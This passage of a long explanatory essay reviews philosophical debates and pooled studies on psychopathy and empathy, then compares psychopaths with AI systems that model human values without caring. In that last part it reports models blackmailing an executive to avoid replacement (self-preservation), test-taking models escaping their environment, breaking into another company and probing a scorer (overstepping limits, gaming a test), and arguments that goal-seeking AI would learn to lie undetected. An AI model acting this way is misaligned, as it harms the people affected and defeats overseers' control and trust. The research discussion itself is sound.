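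Their unusual answers about sacrificial dilemmas and attempted murder also weaken the premise that their moral beliefs are normal. But they still condemned selfish harm, and Roskies's argument relies on judgements of that kind.

### What evidence can do to a claim about concepts

Experiments can bear on internalism even if it is supposed to follow from the meaning of "moral judgement", as "all bachelors are unmarried" follows from the meaning of "bachelor". A real case can refute any claim of necessity, because whatever actually happens is possible. One genuine amoralist would therefore disprove internalism, though no number of well-motivated people could prove it. Such a person would be hard to identify, because internalists and externalists disagree about what makes a moral judgement genuine.

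Cholbi tried to avoid this by defending internalism as the best explanation of why moral beliefs usually motivate people. Internalism then has to be compared with other explanations, and Roskies offers one. She thinks the vmPFC connects moral beliefs to the brain's emotional and motivational systems. Since an injury can cut this connection, it is a fact about how human brains work and not part of what it is to have a moral belief.

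Another approach is to ask people how they use the concept. In 2002 the philosopher Shaun Nichols described to people a psychopathic killer who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. A large majority said that the killer did understand that it was wrong, which suggests that ordinary people are not internalists. Björnsson and colleagues got quite different results when they tried to repeat the study. In their own surveys, people were more willing to credit an unmotivated person with moral understanding than with moral belief, and most seemed to have a partly internalist idea of belief. Nichols's question about understanding therefore made externalism look more popular than it is.

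Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri suggest in *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* (2017) that the dispute over internalism comes from an ambiguity in the everyday word "believe". Someone believes a claim in the thin sense if he takes it to be true, and in the thick sense if he also cares about it or acts on it. A swindler might have only the thin belief that fraud is wrong. Internalism would be true of thick beliefs and false of thin ones, which would explain why both sides find their own view obvious. Whether psychopathic people have even the thin belief is still a question for psychologists.

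In *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar tries to settle what counts as a moral judgement without relying on either side's definition. He treats moral judgement as a natural kind, a category like water or gold whose nature we discover by studying examples, and he draws his criterion from research with the moral/conventional task. By that criterion, psychopathic people's capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent, so they are not clear counterexamples to internalism. But Kumar thinks they are still a problem for internalism because it cannot explain their moral deficits.

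Kumar's middle position fits the small average deficits in moral judgement better than either extreme. But it inherits the weaknesses of the moral/conventional task, and critics doubt that his criterion separates moral judgements from other kinds.

### Feeling or reason

Psychopathy is also evidence in an older dispute. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement grows out of emotions such as sympathy, guilt and anger. Rationalists hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so a wrongdoer is making some kind of mistake in reasoning. The same research cannot fully support both externalism and sentimentalism, because externalists need psychopathic people to make genuine moral judgements, while the sentimentalist case is strongest if their lack of feeling has impaired those judgements.

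Nichols set out the sentimentalist argument in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002). Young children, who reason far less well than adults, can distinguish hitting from talking in class, and so can autistic children who have trouble understanding other people's beliefs. Psychopathic adults reportedly cannot. A lack of general intelligence or of the ability to take another's perspective cannot explain their failure, since children with less of one or the other succeed. Nichols concluded that psychopathic adults lack an emotional response to suffering. The argument is good if the finding about these adults is right, but that finding relies on the same ten patients.

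Jesse Prinz goes further, holding that to judge stealing wrong is to have a sentiment against it, meaning a lasting disposition to feel angry at thieves and guilty about one's own thefts. The feeling need not arise every time, just as a man can be afraid of dogs when none is in sight. If a psychopathic man has no such disposition, his statement that stealing is wrong does not express a moral judgement. Since emotions motivate, Prinz's view leads naturally to internalism.

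Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, disputes the assumption that psychopathic people are perfectly rational. She argues that their practical reason is impaired, so rationalists can explain their immorality as well as sentimentalists can. Newman's card players are the kind of case that would support her argument, because someone who cannot keep track of his goals when circumstances change will find it hard to ask, as Kant required, whether everyone could act as he does.

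The four PCL-R facets could help to decide between Nichols and Maibom. If Nichols is right that missing emotion damages moral judgement, the coldest offenders should judge worst, whereas if Maibom is right that poor practical reasoning damages it, the impulsive and irresponsible ones should. The two relevant studies conflict. Colder men did worse in the study of 109 offenders, which favours Nichols, but reasoned better in the unpublished study of 29.

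Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concluded that rationalism is compatible with the evidence. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, accepts that the deficit is mainly emotional but denies that this refutes rationalism. Drawing on Damasio, he argues that emotions are part of how people respond to reasons. On this view, a man who sees that his lie will ruin a widow and feels nothing has failed to respond to a reason. This defence is more promising than finding faults in every psychopathic person's planning, because it also covers the careful fraudster. However, it concedes most of what sentimentalists claim. The two sides still disagree about whether feelings respond to moral reasons that exist independently of them.

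Chris Zarpentine considers what follows if some psychopathic people are rational amoralists. Rationalists such as Smith think that our concept of a moral requirement is the concept of something reason requires. If reason does not require a psychopathic man to spare his victims, their account would imply that he has no moral duty to spare them. Zarpentine would rather give up the rationalist account of the concept than morality.

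### Autism and moral seriousness

In 2002 Kennett argued that empathy is not necessary for moral agency, using autistic people as her evidence. Many find it hard to tell what others feel, yet they care a great deal about being fair and doing what is right, and some work out explicit rules for treating people well. If psychopathic people were amoral because they lack empathy, other people who have difficulty with empathy should be amoral too. Kennett credited autistic people with a "reverence for reason", an idea she took from Kant, and thought that psychopathic people lack it.

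Critics reply that Kennett used "empathy" for two abilities. Autistic people mainly have difficulty working out what others think and feel, and they often respond strongly once they know that someone is suffering. The autistic boys in the English school study fitted this pattern, with weaker understanding but ordinary guilt. Autistic people are therefore good evidence that a person can be morally serious without reading others easily, but poor evidence that moral seriousness is possible without feeling anything for other people.

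Kennett can still defend a narrower claim, that concern for others does not have to come from sharing their feelings. But even reverence for reason is a kind of feeling, as it was for Kant, who thought that reason produces it. In a 2008 essay on the same comparison, Victoria McGeer suggested that some autistic people's moral concern grows out of a passion for order. If she is right, autism shows that people can become moral through different emotions, and it no longer supports the view that reason is enough.

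### Learning a moral concept and using it

Sentimentalists may be claiming that a person needs certain feelings to acquire moral concepts, or that he needs them every time he makes a moral judgement. A man who went blind at forty still knows that ripe tomatoes are red, although he learned it by sight. Likewise, someone might need to feel distress at other people's suffering to learn what cruelty is, but still recognise it after losing that feeling.

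Roskies holds that the vmPFC is necessary for acquiring moral concepts but not for keeping or using them. She compares patients with vmPFC damage to people with hippocampal damage, who struggle to form new memories but still remember their earlier lives. Nobody doubts that these people believe what they remember about their childhoods. The table shows what each view predicts about moral judgement in people who lack moral feelings.

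| | Injury in adulthood | Injury in infancy | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling needed to acquire moral concepts | Normal | Impaired | Impaired |
| Feeling needed for every judgement | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |
| Feeling not needed | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| What researchers found | Mostly normal | Impaired in two patients | Slightly different on average |

Evidence from the two kinds of brain injury fits Roskies's view best, though the evidence about injury in infancy comes from only two people. The exceptions among adult patients, such as their leniency about attempted murder, suggest that feeling also contributes to some judgements as people make them. Her view also predicts that adult patients would have trouble learning to see the wrong in something they had never considered before their injury, such as publishing a friend's private messages online.

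If psychopathic people have had no moral feelings since childhood, then on the acquisition view their moral judgement should be much worse than it is. Psychopathy fits the view better if they have had weak moral feelings, which were enough for them to learn most of what other people learn. But they would then be poor examples of the amoralist, since someone with weak moral feelings probably has weak moral motivation rather than none.

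Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, rejects the idea that psychopathic people's moral judgement is merely a damaged version of everyone else's. He distinguishes first-order moral judgements, which express a person's real dispositions, from second-order ones, in which a person copies what society approves of to avoid punishment or manipulate people. He argues that psychopathic people's condemnations of harm are mostly second-order, and that their true moral judgements show in how they usually behave. He thinks an "indolent sympathy" underlies these true judgements, letting psychopathic people recognise others' feelings accurately without any wish to help.

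This theory adds a theory of emotion to the inverted-commas reply and has the same weakness. If people's conduct reveals their true moral judgements, hardly anyone can regularly do what they judge wrong, and a heavy drinker who despises himself for neglecting his children must secretly approve of neglecting them. The theory also assumes that psychopathic people's theory of mind is intact, an assumption supported by the easier tests but not by the harder ones.

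Tovar-Bohórquez also claims that psychopathic people live by a different moral order. Evidence that they consistently exploit others is not enough to show this, since a fox consistently hunts hens without having a view about what foxes ought to do. Researchers would have to find psychopathic people applying the standards of that moral order to one another, for example by blaming a fellow swindler for showing mercy.

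## Pooling the studies of empathy, 2022 to the present

Philosophers disagree about whether psychopathic people are amoralists, but both sides rely on experiments that were mostly too small to show whether these people understand others normally. Since 2022, several teams have pooled such studies, and their results seem to conflict. One found a larger deficit in caring than in understanding, another found a slight deficit in understanding, and a third found little evidence of any deficit.

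### Psychopathic groups and antisocial groups

*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), by Campos, Barbosa and colleagues, separates groups with high psychopathy scores from groups defined by antisocial conduct. Its effect sizes are in g, which is nearly the same as d.

The high-psychopathy groups scored 0.40 standard deviations below comparison groups in affective empathy (sharing others' feelings) and 0.22 below in cognitive empathy (understanding them). If one person were picked at random from each group, the psychopathic person would score lower on affective empathy about 61% of the time and on cognitive empathy about 56% of the time. The antisocial groups had a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (0.43) than in affective empathy (0.11).

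Researchers need opposite patterns to rule out the objection that tests of caring are simply harder than tests of understanding. But the two patterns come from different studies of different people, and antisocial groups may do badly on tests of understanding because of poor schooling or heavy drinking. The psychopathic and antisocial groups also overlap, since the PCL-R gives points for criminal conduct.

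### Tests with right and wrong answers

Song and colleagues included only theory of mind tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, so people's ratings of their own insight did not affect the result. Across 42 studies of 7,463 people, the overall correlation between psychopathy and theory of mind was −0.126, with a plausible range of −0.168 to −0.083. Psychopathy accounted for less than 2% of the differences in people's test scores.

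For comparison, Song and colleagues cite pooled correlations of about 0.5 between impaired theory of mind and schizophrenia, 0.28 for depression and 0.21 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Theory of mind is therefore less impaired, on average, in psychopathic people than in people with depression, which is not usually seen as an inability to understand others. Song and colleagues conclude that poor theory of mind is not a core feature of psychopathy.

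The pooled results don't support some refinements of the claim. The correlations with psychopathy were −0.146 for inferring beliefs and intentions and −0.118 for inferring feelings, and the difference was not significant. Many researchers had expected psychopathic people to be good at inferring beliefs and poor at inferring feelings, as the men in Dolan and Fullam's faux pas study seemed to be. The deficit was also about the same whether clinicians had rated the participants' psychopathy (−0.123) or the participants had filled in a questionnaire (−0.129).

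Interpersonal and affective traits, which include charm and manipulation, had a significantly stronger link with poor performance (a correlation of −0.130) than lifestyle and antisocial traits did (−0.112). The gap is too small to matter much, but it is evidence against the idea that cold, manipulative people are especially perceptive. However, Song and colleagues had to group boldness with meanness because too few studies had reported them separately, even though people's ratings of their own understanding had moved in opposite directions for those two traits.

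Song and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may deceive others by relying on general assumptions about what people think, or on shallow flattery, without really understanding the person in front of them. This is close to Mealey's comparison of psychopathic people to a gambler who plays the odds.

### Asking people about their own empathy

Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, pooled 14 studies with a total of 5,328 healthy volunteers, who described both their personalities and their empathy in questionnaires. Psychopathic traits correlated at −0.347 with affective empathy and −0.229 with cognitive empathy. The abstract gives only the affective figure, so someone who read only the abstract could easily assume that cognitive empathy was intact.

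The table converts the differences that Campos and Barbosa's team reported into approximate correlations, so that these results are on the same scale as the others.

| Synthesis | Understanding others | Sharing feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Campos, Barbosa and others: high-psychopathy groups | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| Campos, Barbosa and others: antisocial groups | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Song and colleagues: scored tests only | −0.13 | Not included |
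| Shukla and Upadhyay: questionnaires only | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures for understanding in the first and third rows are almost identical. The questionnaire figures are much larger, as they are in another synthesis from 2022. Burghart and Mier's *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* pooled 72 articles on psychopathy, empathy and the ability to identify one's own emotions, with 15,016 participants. Its main measure of empathy was a questionnaire, and the overall correlation between empathy and psychopathy was −0.31.

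Part of the reason is that psychopathy and empathy questionnaires overlap. Both may ask, in slightly different words, whether other people's troubles bother you, so the answers are bound to agree. Shukla and Upadhyay also cite evidence that people's ratings of their own empathy reflect their motivation to empathise more than their ability. So a man who boasts of not caring what others think may score low on understanding and still read people well.

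Results also varied widely across questionnaire studies. Shukla and Upadhyay calculate that the correlation between psychopathic traits and cognitive empathy in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.64 to 0.18.

Their analysis covered two other traits, and one of them, Machiavellianism, fits the popular image of the psychopath better than psychopathy does. Its correlation was only −0.089 with cognitive empathy but −0.291 with affective empathy. People who set out to manipulate others apparently report nearly normal understanding but markedly less shared feeling. Some stories about psychopaths may be about Machiavellian people.

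### Counting results instead of pooling them

*Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025), a review by Larsen and three colleagues, counts significant results instead of estimating the size of a deficit. Of its 1,672 results, only 182 were significant, and the other 89.11% were null.

Counting significant results can be badly misleading when studies are small. Suppose ten research teams each test 87 people, the average number per study in Larsen's review, and the true correlation is always −0.126. Each team has only about a 21% chance of a significant result, so on average about two will find a deficit and eight will not. Someone who counts these results may conclude that there is no deficit, even though pooling the 870 participants gives a plausible range of about −0.19 to −0.06, which excludes zero. With a hundred such studies, about 80% would still be null, but the pooled estimate would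 be far more precise.

Larsen and his colleagues had a serious reason not to pool the studies. According to the passages that Palo Alto University quotes, more than a third of the studies reported their statistics incompletely, and more than a fifth of all test results were not reported. About half of the results in a pooled analysis would have been missing or guessed. Pooling works only if the missing results resemble the reported ones, and researchers are more likely to leave out results that were not significant. If half of the results were missing and the missing half averaged zero, a pooled correlation of −0.126 would be twice as large as it should be.

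Song and colleagues had a more manageable literature because they needed only scored tests and wrote to researchers for missing figures. They also checked for signs of unpublished studies. Their statistical correction implied that the missing studies had found larger deficits than the published ones, and it strengthened the correlation to −0.164. Such corrections usually weaken an effect, so this result gives no reason to think that selective publication created the deficit.

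### How many significant results to expect

Of the 1,672 tests, 182 were significant. If psychopathy were unrelated to empathy, we would still expect about 84 tests (5%) to be significant by chance.

If every test had involved a deficit as large as the one Song and colleagues found, about 364 of the 1,672 tests should have been significant, since the median power of their studies was 21.8%. The actual number was 182, which is half that but more than twice what chance would give. We would expect about this many if a third of the tests involved a real deficit of that size and the rest involved none, or if every test involved a weaker deficit, with a correlation of about 0.08.

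This calculation is rough. The 1,672 tests were not independent, because there were about 25 per study, often on the same people. Chance would almost never produce more than about 110 significant results in that many independent tests, but with related tests, a few unusual samples could produce many more. Song's studies included students and children and measured only understanding, whereas Larsen's also covered shared feelings and the recognition of emotions. The calculation also uses the median power in place of the average. If researchers left null results out of their papers, the true share of significant results would be lower than 10.89%.

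The direction of the 182 results also matters, because chance alone would produce about as many advantages as deficits, whereas nearly all of them would be deficits if the impairment were real.

The count is much stronger evidence against a large deficit. If the questionnaire correlation of −0.347 for affective empathy held in these samples, a study of 87 people would detect it more than 90% of the time. Even if only a quarter of the 1,672 tests had measured affective empathy, they should have produced about 380 significant results, twice the total that Larsen and his colleagues found. Most people with high PCL-R scores therefore cannot fit the popular image of a person with no feeling for others, at least as these tests measure such feeling.

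### Why larger studies should find more

With a true correlation of −0.126, a study of 50 people has about a 14% chance of a significant result, and a study of 400 has about a 71% chance. The share of null results should therefore fall steeply as sample size increases, but in Larsen's review it rose from 81.45% to 89.29%. Selective reporting would explain this, because researchers may never write up a null result from 30 people but probably will write up one from 300 people they spent years testing.

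That is a good argument, but the published figures leave some doubt about it. A study's power depends on the size of the deficit it is meant to detect. The 66 studies had 5,711 participants in total, so at most 14 could have had the 388 people that Song and colleagues recommend for finding a small deficit. An average study of 87 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.3 or larger. Most of the "high-powered" studies therefore probably had high power only to detect a much larger deficit than the one in dispute.

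The percentages are also hard to reconcile. The share of nulls among all the results, 89.11%, is almost the same as the share in high-powered studies. If the two groups made up all 1,672 results, only about 37 came from low-powered studies, and about seven of those were significant. A difference based on so few results would not be statistically significant, though the abstract reports that it is. The comparison presumably left out some results, but it is too weak to show that the small deficit is an illusion.

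Larsen writes in Aeon that "high-quality studies", which he describes as using more rigid statistical methods, had 94.77% nulls. This figure is not in the review's abstract and is different from the 89.29% for high-powered studies. It probably comes from a separate comparison, since the review attributes the significant results to "the use of flexible analyses". An analysis is flexible if researchers can try several ways of dividing up the participants or the scores and report whichever gives a significant result.

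The results are 94.77% null and 5.23% significant, which looks almost exactly like chance, but strict methods also make real differences harder to find. One common method requires stronger evidence from each test when a study runs many. With 25 people in each group, a single test has only a 22% chance of detecting a gap of d = 0.25. If the study runs ten tests and corrects for the number, the chance on each falls to about 4%, and about 96% of the results will be null even though the deficit is real.

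In the essay, Larsen says the evidence is "arguably as close as you get to proving a negative". The review concludes only that there is little evidence of a difference, which is much easier to defend. If a study of 87 people finds a correlation of zero, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.21 and 0.21. That range includes the small deficits in understanding and sharing other people's feelings that Campos and Barbosa's team found in high-psychopathy groups.

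### Prisoners compared with other prisoners

The syntheses also differ in their participants. Song and colleagues found a correlation of −0.170 in community samples and −0.107 in samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions, and only the community result was significant. Psychopathic prisoners may still have a deficit, because the plausible range for the institutional samples, −0.237 to 0.023, includes the community figure, and the two kinds of sample did not differ significantly. The studies that used clinicians' ratings, the closest match to Larsen's, did show a significant deficit.

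We should also expect weaker results in prison, because studies there often compare psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners, who may have problems of their own. Suppose that other prisoners are 0.43 standard deviations below ordinary people in understanding, the deficit that Campos and Barbosa's team found for antisocial groups, and that psychopathic prisoners are 0.50 below. A study of prisoners alone would find a gap of only 0.07 and would almost certainly report a null result, although both groups understand others less well than most people do.

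The right comparison depends on the question. A parole board has to choose among prisoners, so it needs to know whether a high score distinguishes one prisoner from another. Larsen's review gives the board good reason not to infer a lack of empathy from a high score. Finding out whether psychopathic people understand others as well as most people do requires a comparison with the general population.

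### The version that survives

In both scored tests and questionnaires, psychopathic people understand others slightly less well on average, and their deficit in shared feeling is too small to mean that they feel nothing. These findings contradict the claim that psychopathic people understand others perfectly but feel nothing for them, and also the claim that their empathy is the same as everyone else's, unless "the same" means that no large difference exists among offenders.

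The evidence best supports the view that psychopathic people are somewhat below average in understanding others and further below average in caring about them. Radecki and colleagues' questionnaire results from 804 prisoners, published after Larsen's search of studies up to 2023, fit this view. The evidence for slightly worse understanding is fairly good, because it comes from tests with right and wrong answers. The evidence that caring is worse affected is weaker, because much of it comes from asking people how much they care. No synthesis has pooled tests of whether people will make sacrifices to help others, as Song and colleagues did for tests of understanding.

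It remains possible that psychopathic people can empathise but seldom do so unprompted. If so, questionnaires, which mostly ask what people usually do, should show a larger deficit in understanding than scored tests. The deficit is larger (−0.23 compared with −0.13), but overlapping questions could produce the same gap. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving participants a scored test and asking people who know them well how often the participants notice what others feel.

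## The comparison with AI that models human values without caring about them

Pooled studies suggest that psychopathic people understand others slightly less well than average and care about them somewhat less. People who compare AI systems with psychopaths usually imagine something more extreme, a system that understands people perfectly and is indifferent to them. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have described such a machine without relying on psychopathy.

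### From possible minds to newspaper headlines

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human might therefore aim only to count the grains of sand on one island.

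Bostrom argues that a machine could work out what is good and still not want it. He draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, but his thesis could survive even if Hume is wrong. If motivational internalism is true and some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine could still have a stronger desire that overrides them, or become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It implies that intelligence alone wouldn't prevent AI systems from being indifferent to people, but it doesn't predict that they will be.

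By 2013, AI safety writers were illustrating this point with a genie that can understand a wish perfectly and still grant something else, if what the wisher meant is not among its goals. They were answering critics who had said that a machine too stupid to understand "make people happy" would be too stupid to be dangerous. They argued that designers have to write the machine's goals before it is clever enough to help them, and that once it is clever enough, it has no reason to correct their mistakes.

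Journalists preferred to compare AI to psychopaths rather than genies. Nerantzi lists headlines such as "Meet Norman, the world's first psychopath AI" (2018) and "All AIs are psychopaths" (2020). Norman was an image-captioning program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its makers trained it on captions from a web forum about gruesome deaths, and it then described inkblots as scenes of violent death. It had no goals and no model of anyone's mind, so it resembled neither the genie nor a swindler.

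Nerantzi tries to make the comparison precise. She compares AI agents that choose whichever action best serves a given goal with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not erratic or impulsive. She calls both "amoral calculators" because they reason well about how to reach their goals and have no guilt or compassion to restrain them.

In July 2026 an L.A. Times column applied the comparison to a real event. OpenAI had disclosed that models taking a test of hacking ability had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The column lists law-breaking, lying, recklessness and lack of remorse as traits that help define a psychopath, and finds them all in the most powerful AI models. That list is closer to antisocial personality disorder than to the cold, careful type Nerantzi has in mind. The column says the models were trying to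 get the test's answers, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the newspaper that he didn't think the models wanted to harm Hugging Face. He said they wanted to pass the test and "didn't care what damage was caused". Roman Yampolskiy, another AI safety researcher, said the event was not evidence of consciousness or malice. Both described a system in which harm to others had no influence on its choice of actions.

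### Knowledge that carries no weight

A system can predict harm accurately without avoiding it. Suppose a company uses a program to sell funeral plans to widows. The program predicts that for every 100 widows, an honest message will sell 10 plans and one buyer will regret it, while a message that plays on loneliness will sell 30 plans and 24 buyers will regret it.

If the program counts only sales, it will send the manipulative message, and better predictions of regret would not change that. If the predictions stay the same but each regretted purchase cancels out a fraction *w* of a sale, the honest message is worth 10 − *w* and the manipulative one 30 − 24*w*. The program will then choose the honest message once *w* is above 20/23, or about 0.87.

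The resemblance between Blair's model of psychopathy and an AI that models human values without caring about them is real but abstract. A chess program that does not take its opponent's feelings into account has the same form, and people do not consider it a psychopath.

Better knowledge of people can even make an AI that doesn't care about them more harmful. A manipulative program that can tell which widows are loneliest will message them first. Rice and Harris had the same worry about teaching psychopathic patients to read other people's feelings.

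### Where the comparison fits badly

A swindler wants money, admiration and perhaps excitement. An AI system has no such wants unless its design or training produces something like them. The program that sells funeral plans is not selfish, because the profits go to the company. Bostrom points out that an AI agent need not value its own survival, but that almost any goal gives it a reason to survive, since it usually can't finish its task if it no longer exists. "Self-interest" in an AI agent could therefore be a by-product of its task. Prison can deter a swindler by taking away things he wants for himself, but a penalty would deter such an agent only if it interfered with the task.

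Feeling is another difference. Nerantzi accepts that psychopathic people are sentient and could in principle feel guilt, while there is currently no evidence that AI systems feel anything. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* that psychopathic people may have blunted emotional machinery, but an AI companion, a chatbot designed for a lasting relationship with its user, has none.

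Patterns in training text can also explain how a chatbot that models human values without caring about them can seem to care. Abrupt sentences, hedging and repetition tend to accompany distress in that text, so when a user writes this way, the chatbot produces the kind of reply that goes with distress. It names the feeling, rephrases what the user said, calls the reaction understandable, mentions something from an earlier conversation and matches the user's vocabulary. If a designer forbids all this in a settings file, the chatbot will seem cold, although its ability to detect distress is unchanged. People rate AI-written sympathy highly, but their ratings fall when they learn that an AI wrote it.

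Cleckley thought his patients similarly produced the right words without the feeling behind them. But some psychopathic offenders' brain responses to other people's pain increased when experimenters told them to empathise, so they evidently had a response that could be strengthened. When a designer tells a chatbot to be warmer, the only certain change is in its text.

Nerantzi deals with impulsiveness by limiting the comparison to subclinical psychopaths. This weakens her evidence, because the main experiment she cites on moral understanding is Blair's study of hospital patients, who were not the successful, calculating people she means.

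The claim that psychopathic people fully understand others is also weak support for the worry about AI, given the pooled results on theory of mind. But the worry doesn't depend on that claim, because researchers can test an AI system's understanding and conduct directly.

A child's upbringing also differs from a language model's training. A child who responds weakly to other people's distress still grows up among people who can scold him, forgive him or refuse to play with him. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer. Fabes and colleagues cite research showing that raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that confirms their beliefs to an accurate one. This training is more likely to make a model flatter people than treat them coldly.

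### What tests of AI models have found

Researchers have given language models many of the tests that psychologists use on people. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse on tests of social blunders. Further tests suggested that it could work out what the characters in the stories knew but was reluctant to commit to a conclusion. As with psychopathic offenders, a poor score did not necessarily mean poor understanding.

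Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that most such tests measure whether a model can predict someone's behaviour, but not whether it uses the prediction. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who expects his opponent to choose rock should choose paper. They found that some models which predicted well still adapted poorly, even to very simple partners. Psychologists drew a similar distinction between psychopathic people's ability to take another's perspective and their tendency to do so. However, a model's failure may come from weak reasoning rather than anything resembling indifference.

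Hua Shen and colleagues (2025) also found gaps between the values that language models state and the choices they make. They asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed those values and actions that went against them, and the answers often did not match.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a more dramatic case in the same year. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an invented firm's email. In one test, a model found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so in most runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed him anyway.

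The experiment doesn't establish that the models knew blackmail was wrong and didn't care, though it looks that way. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't end it, so the models seem to have given the objection to blackmail some weight, though not enough. People who do what they think is wrong under pressure are in a similar position, and most of them are not psychopathic. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what determined its choice.

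In 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that a Claude model contained internal patterns corresponding to emotions such as fear and calm. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to resort to blackmail, and strengthening the pattern for calm made it less likely. Fabes and colleagues may be right that such a system feels nothing, but it would be too strong to say that nothing in it functions even partly like an emotion. In one respect the result reverses the comparison with psychopaths, because harmful conduct became more common as an emotion-like state grew stronger.

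### Training a model to answer like a psychopath

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, made models more callous to study them. The Dark Triad consists of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which means they trained the models further on a small set of examples. Each example paired an item from a personality questionnaire with the most extreme answer. The psychopathy set had 64 items, but OpenAI's rules excluded 20 of them for its own models. The Machiavellian set had only 36.

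For each trait, they also trained a version on the opposite answers. Including the versions that combined all three traits, there were 56 fine-tuned models. They gave each model a different set of questionnaires, moral dilemmas and choices about lying, five times. The table compares the original models with those trained on the psychopathy items.

| Measure | Original models | After psychopathy training |
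|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.96 |
| Self-rated understanding of others' feelings (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 |
| Absence of pleasure in others' suffering (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.89 |
| Harmful acts endorsed when they serve a greater good | 49.6% | 70.6% |
| Harmful acts endorsed when nothing justifies them | 22.3% | 50.2% |
| Selfish lies told (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.53 |

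The models trained on the psychopathy items rated their understanding about as highly as before, while their answers became much more callous. This is a small-scale example of the strong form of the claim about psychopathy. The results on lies and dilemmas are the most informative because the training examples were all questionnaire items. The rise in psychopathy scores is less surprising because the test questionnaires, though they shared no items with the training ones, covered much the same attitudes in different words. The same problem inflates correlations in studies of people.

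The models had also learned from a lot of text about psychopaths, including the popular idea that they read people well and feel nothing. A model playing a psychopath will reproduce that idea whether or not it is true. The experiment therefore isn't independent evidence that understanding can exist without caring, and nobody tested whether the models' actual understanding had changed.

Lulla and colleagues say that their models mirrored the results of their study of 318 people, but the match is loose. The models trained on psychopathy items scored higher on Machiavellianism than on psychopathy. In the human study, the statistical model for narcissism predicted new people's scores less accurately than guessing the average, so there was little pattern for the AI models to mirror. Lulla and colleagues also call pleasure in others' suffering the central link between the three traits, though a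 lack of sympathy was more central in their network analysis. Their significance tests treated repeated runs as separate observations, but the runs came from only seven original models. The fine-tuned models also followed ordinary instructions poorly, which makes them poor examples of capable manipulators.

The study does show that a small amount of training can shift a model substantially in either direction. Models trained on the opposite answers scored lower than the originals on all three traits. If 36 answers can make a model respond more callously, a similar number might make it respond more kindly, though it is easier to give kind answers than to act kindly.

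### Whether knowing human values makes AI safer

Optimists about AI think the genie argument rests on an outdated assumption, that designers would have to fix a machine's goals before it understood anything. Language models first learn from human writing what people mean by honesty or harm, and developers then train them to behave accordingly. The developers don't have to define honesty in code, because examples are enough to pick out a concept the model already has. Optimists add that today's models not only understand instructions but usually carry them out as the user intended.

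This is a good reply to the part of the argument about the order of events, but it leaves open which values the later training instils. A model that gives honest answers because raters reward them may have come to value honesty or only the raters' approval, and it will behave the same way in both cases until a lie would please the raters more.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the optimists are right about current language models and wrong about what will follow them. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he says AI can achieve impressive things in two ways. One is to imitate people, which he thinks is how language models get nearly all their abilities. Most people are not ruthless, so the models that imitate them aren't either. The other is to search for whatever actions bring about a goal. Such a system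 turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because a lie that nobody discovers doesn't hinder its goal.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that imitation can't lead to superintelligence. In it, millions of AI systems are sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented science and industry. To do the same, the systems would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks the only one that would work for so long is judging ideas by their results. Over the centuries, what the systems had learned from human text would matter less and less.

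A commenter on the essay objected that people also judge ideas by results, yet social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A system that imitates people well might acquire something like those instincts and keep them as it learns. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before or after a month of study but not the learning itself. That may be true of today's models, but it is a claim about their limits, not about ruthlessness. The commenter also noted that developers now rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful results. This offers a way to test Byrnes's view. If he is right, a model that gets more of its ability from rewards and less from imitation should take less account of the damage it does along the way.

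### Proposals for artificial empathy

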